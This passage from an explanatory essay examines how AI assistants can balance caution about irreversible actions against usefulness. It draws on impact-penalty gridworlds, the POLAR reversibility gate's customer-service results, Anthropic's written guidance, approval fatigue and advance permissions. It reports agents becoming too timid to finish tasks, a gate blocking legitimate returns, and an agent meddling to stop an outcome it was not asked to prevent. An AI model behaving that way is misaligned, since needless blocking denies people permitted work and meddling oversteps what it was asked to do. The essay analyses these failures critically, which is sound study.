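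In the same experiments, the agent became so timid when *λ* was above 1 that it never reached its target. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 but also ended the game, after which the agent could pursue none of the extra goals. The penalty for finishing was therefore *λ*, leaving a net reward of 1 − *λ*. At 0.67 the agent still gains 0.33 by finishing, but at 1.5 it would lose 0.5, so it does better to stay where it is. Part of this result comes from the way the game ends, since Ana's assistant doesn't stop existing when it sends a letter. Still, the formula treats an option lost through damage the same as one given up to finish the job. It also penalises gains in ability, not just losses, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that this can impede changes people want.

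A badly chosen penalty can also make an agent meddle. In another gridworld, a plate of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Agents whose penalty compared the present state with the starting state took the plate off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat the sushi, which can't be undone. An assistant with the same penalty might hide papers that Ben is about to shred. This incentive disappears if the penalty instead compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

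Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty weight *λ* gradually until the agent does something useful, so that its first failures are at least timid ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the method to language-model agents, using a weight that rises after bad outcomes and falls after safe ones. But if the weight rises only after a loss, it may rise too late to prevent an irreversible one, such as the loss of Ana's archive.

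The original formulas require too much computation to be practical in an office. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a situation with a billion possible states has about a billion billion pairs.

### A gate that looks for a way back

A gate avoids this calculation by checking only the actions an agent proposes. In *POLAR*, a person writes down beforehand how each tool's effects can be undone. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and scores each step.

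| What the step relies on | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the change | *w* |
| The change is reversible while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for the change at some cost | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Nothing, because the change uses something up or has an outside effect | 0 |

Here *w* is how confident the person is in the entry, and the loss is a number between 0 and 1 for costs such as a cancellation fee. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80. Suppose undoing a booking takes two steps, an exact reversal (*w* = 1) and a cancellation (*w* = 0.95, loss = 0.1). The steps score 1 and 0.855, so the sequence scores 0.855 and the booking goes ahead. If the plan also included an email to the customer, the plan would score 0 and the gate would block it.

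Basing the score on the weakest step makes sense because a recovery can fail if one step is missing. But the score doesn't add up small losses, so ten bookings that each have a cancellation fee get the same score as one.

The researchers tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Each of six models attempted 50 tasks three times in each setting, with and without the gate. The table gives each model's average task reward at the airline without the gate, then the change in average reward with the gate on.

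| Model | Airline reward without gate | Change, airline | Change, shop | Change, telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

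Average reward was higher with the gate in eight of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, the gate helped the four weaker models and hurt the two strongest. Qwen3.5 27B's average reward fell by 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.232) when compared on the same tasks and attempts. The interval for gpt-oss-120B includes zero, so its loss could be due to chance. Chance can also exaggerate the overall pattern, because a model that happens to do badly without the gate will seem to gain from it.

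The timidity problem is clearest in the shop. The gate blocked gpt-oss-120B 150 times when it tried to process a return and 103 times when it tried to process an exchange, because both tools have effects outside the system. But customers often contact a shop to return something. *POLAR* offers this as a plausible explanation for the losses there, though nobody checked which of the blocked calls customers had wanted.

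A higher reward also doesn't show that the search for a way back was useful. In a separate airline test with Qwen3 8B, the gate counted only exact reversals. The airline's tools have none, so the gate blocked nearly every change. The model's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. An agent that makes many wrong changes may do better just by making fewer changes of any kind. Reward doesn't measure prevented harm either, since it can rise when the gate stops a harmless mistake and fall when the gate stops a dangerous action that the task required.

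The researchers also tried a gate in which a second model read the conversation and judged the proposed call. At the shop, gpt-oss-120B scored 0.455 with no gate, 0.401 with this one and 0.213 with POLAR's. The comparison is rough, because the researchers adapted this gate from someone else's method. At the airline, POLAR's gate did better for all six models. Still, it makes sense that a gate would obstruct a shop less if it takes into account what the customer asked for as well as whether anyone can undo the result.

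The software can also ask for confirmation instead of refusing. Asking might have saved many of the returns, but the surviving records for that setting conflict, and *POLAR* leaves out the comparison.

### Guidance in words

Developers can also describe the balance they want and leave the assistant to apply it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, describes how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave and helps shape its training. It treats timidity as a real failure, saying that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe and that the risks of too much caution are as real to Anthropic as the risks of harm. Anthropic wants Claude not to refuse reasonable requests because of very unlikely harms, or check in more than it needs to on simple tasks.

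The same document also tells Claude not to take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm", even if someone asks for them. Read literally, that would stop Claude from deleting any folder that Ana might later miss slightly, even if she told it to. Elsewhere, Anthropic treats reversibility as one consideration alongside how likely the harm is, how many people it affects and whether the person consented. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. On that reading, Claude can delete an old party invitation when Ana asks, but should be far more reluctant to delete the only copy of her accounts.

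Both passages concern irreversible harm, which is narrower than irreversible action. Sending a payment reminder can't be undone, but it normally harms nobody, so Claude has no reason to leave it in the drafts folder. POLAR's gate scores any outside effect as 0, harmful or not. An assistant following written guidance can make this distinction because it reads the request along with the tool's description.

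Anthropic also advises Claude to act on doubts before starting a task, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through. Stopping partway can do more harm than either finishing or never starting.

Guidance of this kind relies on the assistant's judgment, which failed when it misread Ana. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every case, but it thinks rules make most sense where errors are so serious that people need predictable behaviour. An assistant could combine the two, with a fixed rule against destroying sole copies or locking Ana out of her accounts and more room for judgment about letters and orders.

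Claude also has to follow the guidance in practice. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. General instructions to be careful can also make a model too cautious. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 such an instruction, it held back on twice as many of the tasks it should have done.

### How many questions Ana will read

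An assistant that can't decide whether to act can ask Ana. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes how Claude Code, the company's programming tool, does this. By default it can read files in its working folder without asking, but it needs approval before it changes code or systems. The user can also stop it at any time.

When Waghmare and Sufi replayed ordinary tasks, they found that asking before any change would have produced about 1.6 questions per task. At 30 tasks a day, Ana would get 47 questions, some of them while she was with a client.

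A high approval rate doesn't show that Ana is reading the requests. Suppose three requests in every 100 are mistakes and she never refuses a good one. She approves 97% of requests if she catches every mistake, 98% if she catches two thirds of them, 99% if she catches one third, and 100% if she catches none. A developer who doesn't know how often the assistant is wrong therefore can't tell from a 99% approval rate whether the assistant makes few mistakes or Ana is missing most of them.

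Measuring how many bad requests she refuses would be more informative. With her agreement, the software could occasionally insert a request that she should clearly refuse, such as deleting this year's accounts, and not act on her answer. If she approves several of these, the assistant shouldn't treat her other approvals as evidence of what she wants.

People may also pay less attention when they keep seeing the same kind of request, an effect known as habituation. If that happens to Ana, extra questions can make her less safe. Suppose the assistant plans 100 doubtful actions a week and three are mistakes, including two of the ten most serious actions. If it asks only about those ten, she reads carefully and catches 90% of the mistakes she sees, or 1.8 a week. If it asks about all 100, she skims and catches 20%, or 0.6 a week. Asking about everything would catch more mistakes only if she still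 noticed more than 60% of them.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assistant choosing the right ten actions. If it chose them at random, they would contain 0.3 mistakes on average. Ana would catch 0.27 a week by reading them carefully, and would do better to skim all 100. Asking fewer questions is therefore safe only to the extent that the assistant can tell which actions are serious, or that something other than Ana's attention protects her from the rest.

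### Committing without asking every time

An assistant that pauses before each irreversible action could delay many of the tasks Ana wants finished, since that action often comes at the end. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions look irreversible, or one in 125. But if a task takes 25 actions and never includes more than one irreversible action, the assistant would pause in one task out of five. When it writes letters for her, it would pause in nearly all of them.

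The assistant can reduce interruptions by saving its questions for one daily review. At four o'clock each day, Ana could look through the letters waiting to go out, with the doubtful ones at the top. Reading 20 letters together takes less effort than stopping work 20 times. But a batch is easy to approve without reading, as with the list of 140 folders, and some actions can't wait. Delays also accumulate when one commitment depends on the reply to another. If the assistant has to book a room, then a caterer, then a speaker, and then send invitations, daily reviews can delay the invitations by up to four days.

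Ana can avoid these delays by giving permission in advance. Claude Code lets users grant lasting permission for routine tasks they trust it with. Ana might let her assistant chase any invoice more than 30 days late, sending each client at most three reminders. She might also let it spend up to £200 on each order of office supplies and £500 a week in total. The weekly limit restricts how much small losses can add up, a risk that POLAR's weakest-step score doesn't measure. If she checks the orders every four weeks, she can lose at most £2,000 before noticing a problem.

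But an assistant can misread a permission as well as a request. If Ana had allowed it to send routine notices to clients, it would have sent the notice about new terms to her largest client with her apparent approval. She could exclude clients she is negotiating with, if someone keeps the list up to date. Permissions should also expire or come up for review, since what Ana wants will change. They work best where a limit on money, recipients or numbers contains the damage even if the assistant has misunderstood her completely.

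Outside those limits, the assistant can match its caution to the stakes by weighing the £1 a question costs Ana against the loss her answer might prevent. It should then ask about even a tiny chance of losing £20,000, but never about a spelling mistake that would cost her 50p.

This rule addresses much of the concern about timidity, because most permanent actions in an office have low stakes. The rule's weakness is that the assistant has to estimate the loss. It can do that fairly well for a bank transfer, where the sum is on the screen, but its estimate for the box with the wedding photograph was far too low.

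The assistant can also finish a task in a way that leaves more room for correction. A preference for reversible actions does little harm when it only decides between two ways of getting the job done. For example, the assistant can move a folder to an archive instead of deleting it, or send a new newsletter to five friendly clients before the other 55. When the reversible option costs more money, the assistant can compare average costs. Suppose a non-refundable train ticket costs £80 and a fully refundable one costs £95. If *p* is the chance that Ana will cancel, the refundable ticket costs her 95(1 − *p*) pounds on average, which is less than £80 if *p* is above about 16%. If she is almost certain to travel, the assistant should buy the non-refundable ticket.

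### Work that still loses

These measures help least when commitments come quickly and each depends on the one before. In a live negotiation or an auction, the assistant can't save its questions until four o'clock, and the other side may withdraw if it pauses to ask. Ana can set a highest price in advance, but she can't foresee every offer. She has to choose between narrow limits, which will lose her some good deals, and wide limits, which mean accepting that the assistant may close a bad one.

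Some actions are useful only because they are hard to undo. A supplier may give Ana a discount on an order she can't cancel, because a firm order lets the supplier plan. A promise reassures a client less if Ana reserves the right to change her mind. And when a former client wants his records erased, the deletion has to be permanent. An assistant that always chooses the reversible version will get worse terms or fail at the task.

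Work also suffers when the assistant can't reach Ana and waiting causes harm, as it would have with her office lease. Advance permission helps only in emergencies she has thought of.

The hardest tasks to delegate involve many small, permanent choices that depend on private reasons, such as sorting Ana's parents' papers. A spending limit wouldn't stop an assistant from throwing away a photograph, and a general rule about what to keep wouldn't save a shopping list in her mother's handwriting. If the assistant asks about every sheet, Ana might as well sort the boxes herself. It could still save her days of work without discarding anything by scanning every page, grouping the papers by date and finding the bank statements, but she would have to decide what to throw away.
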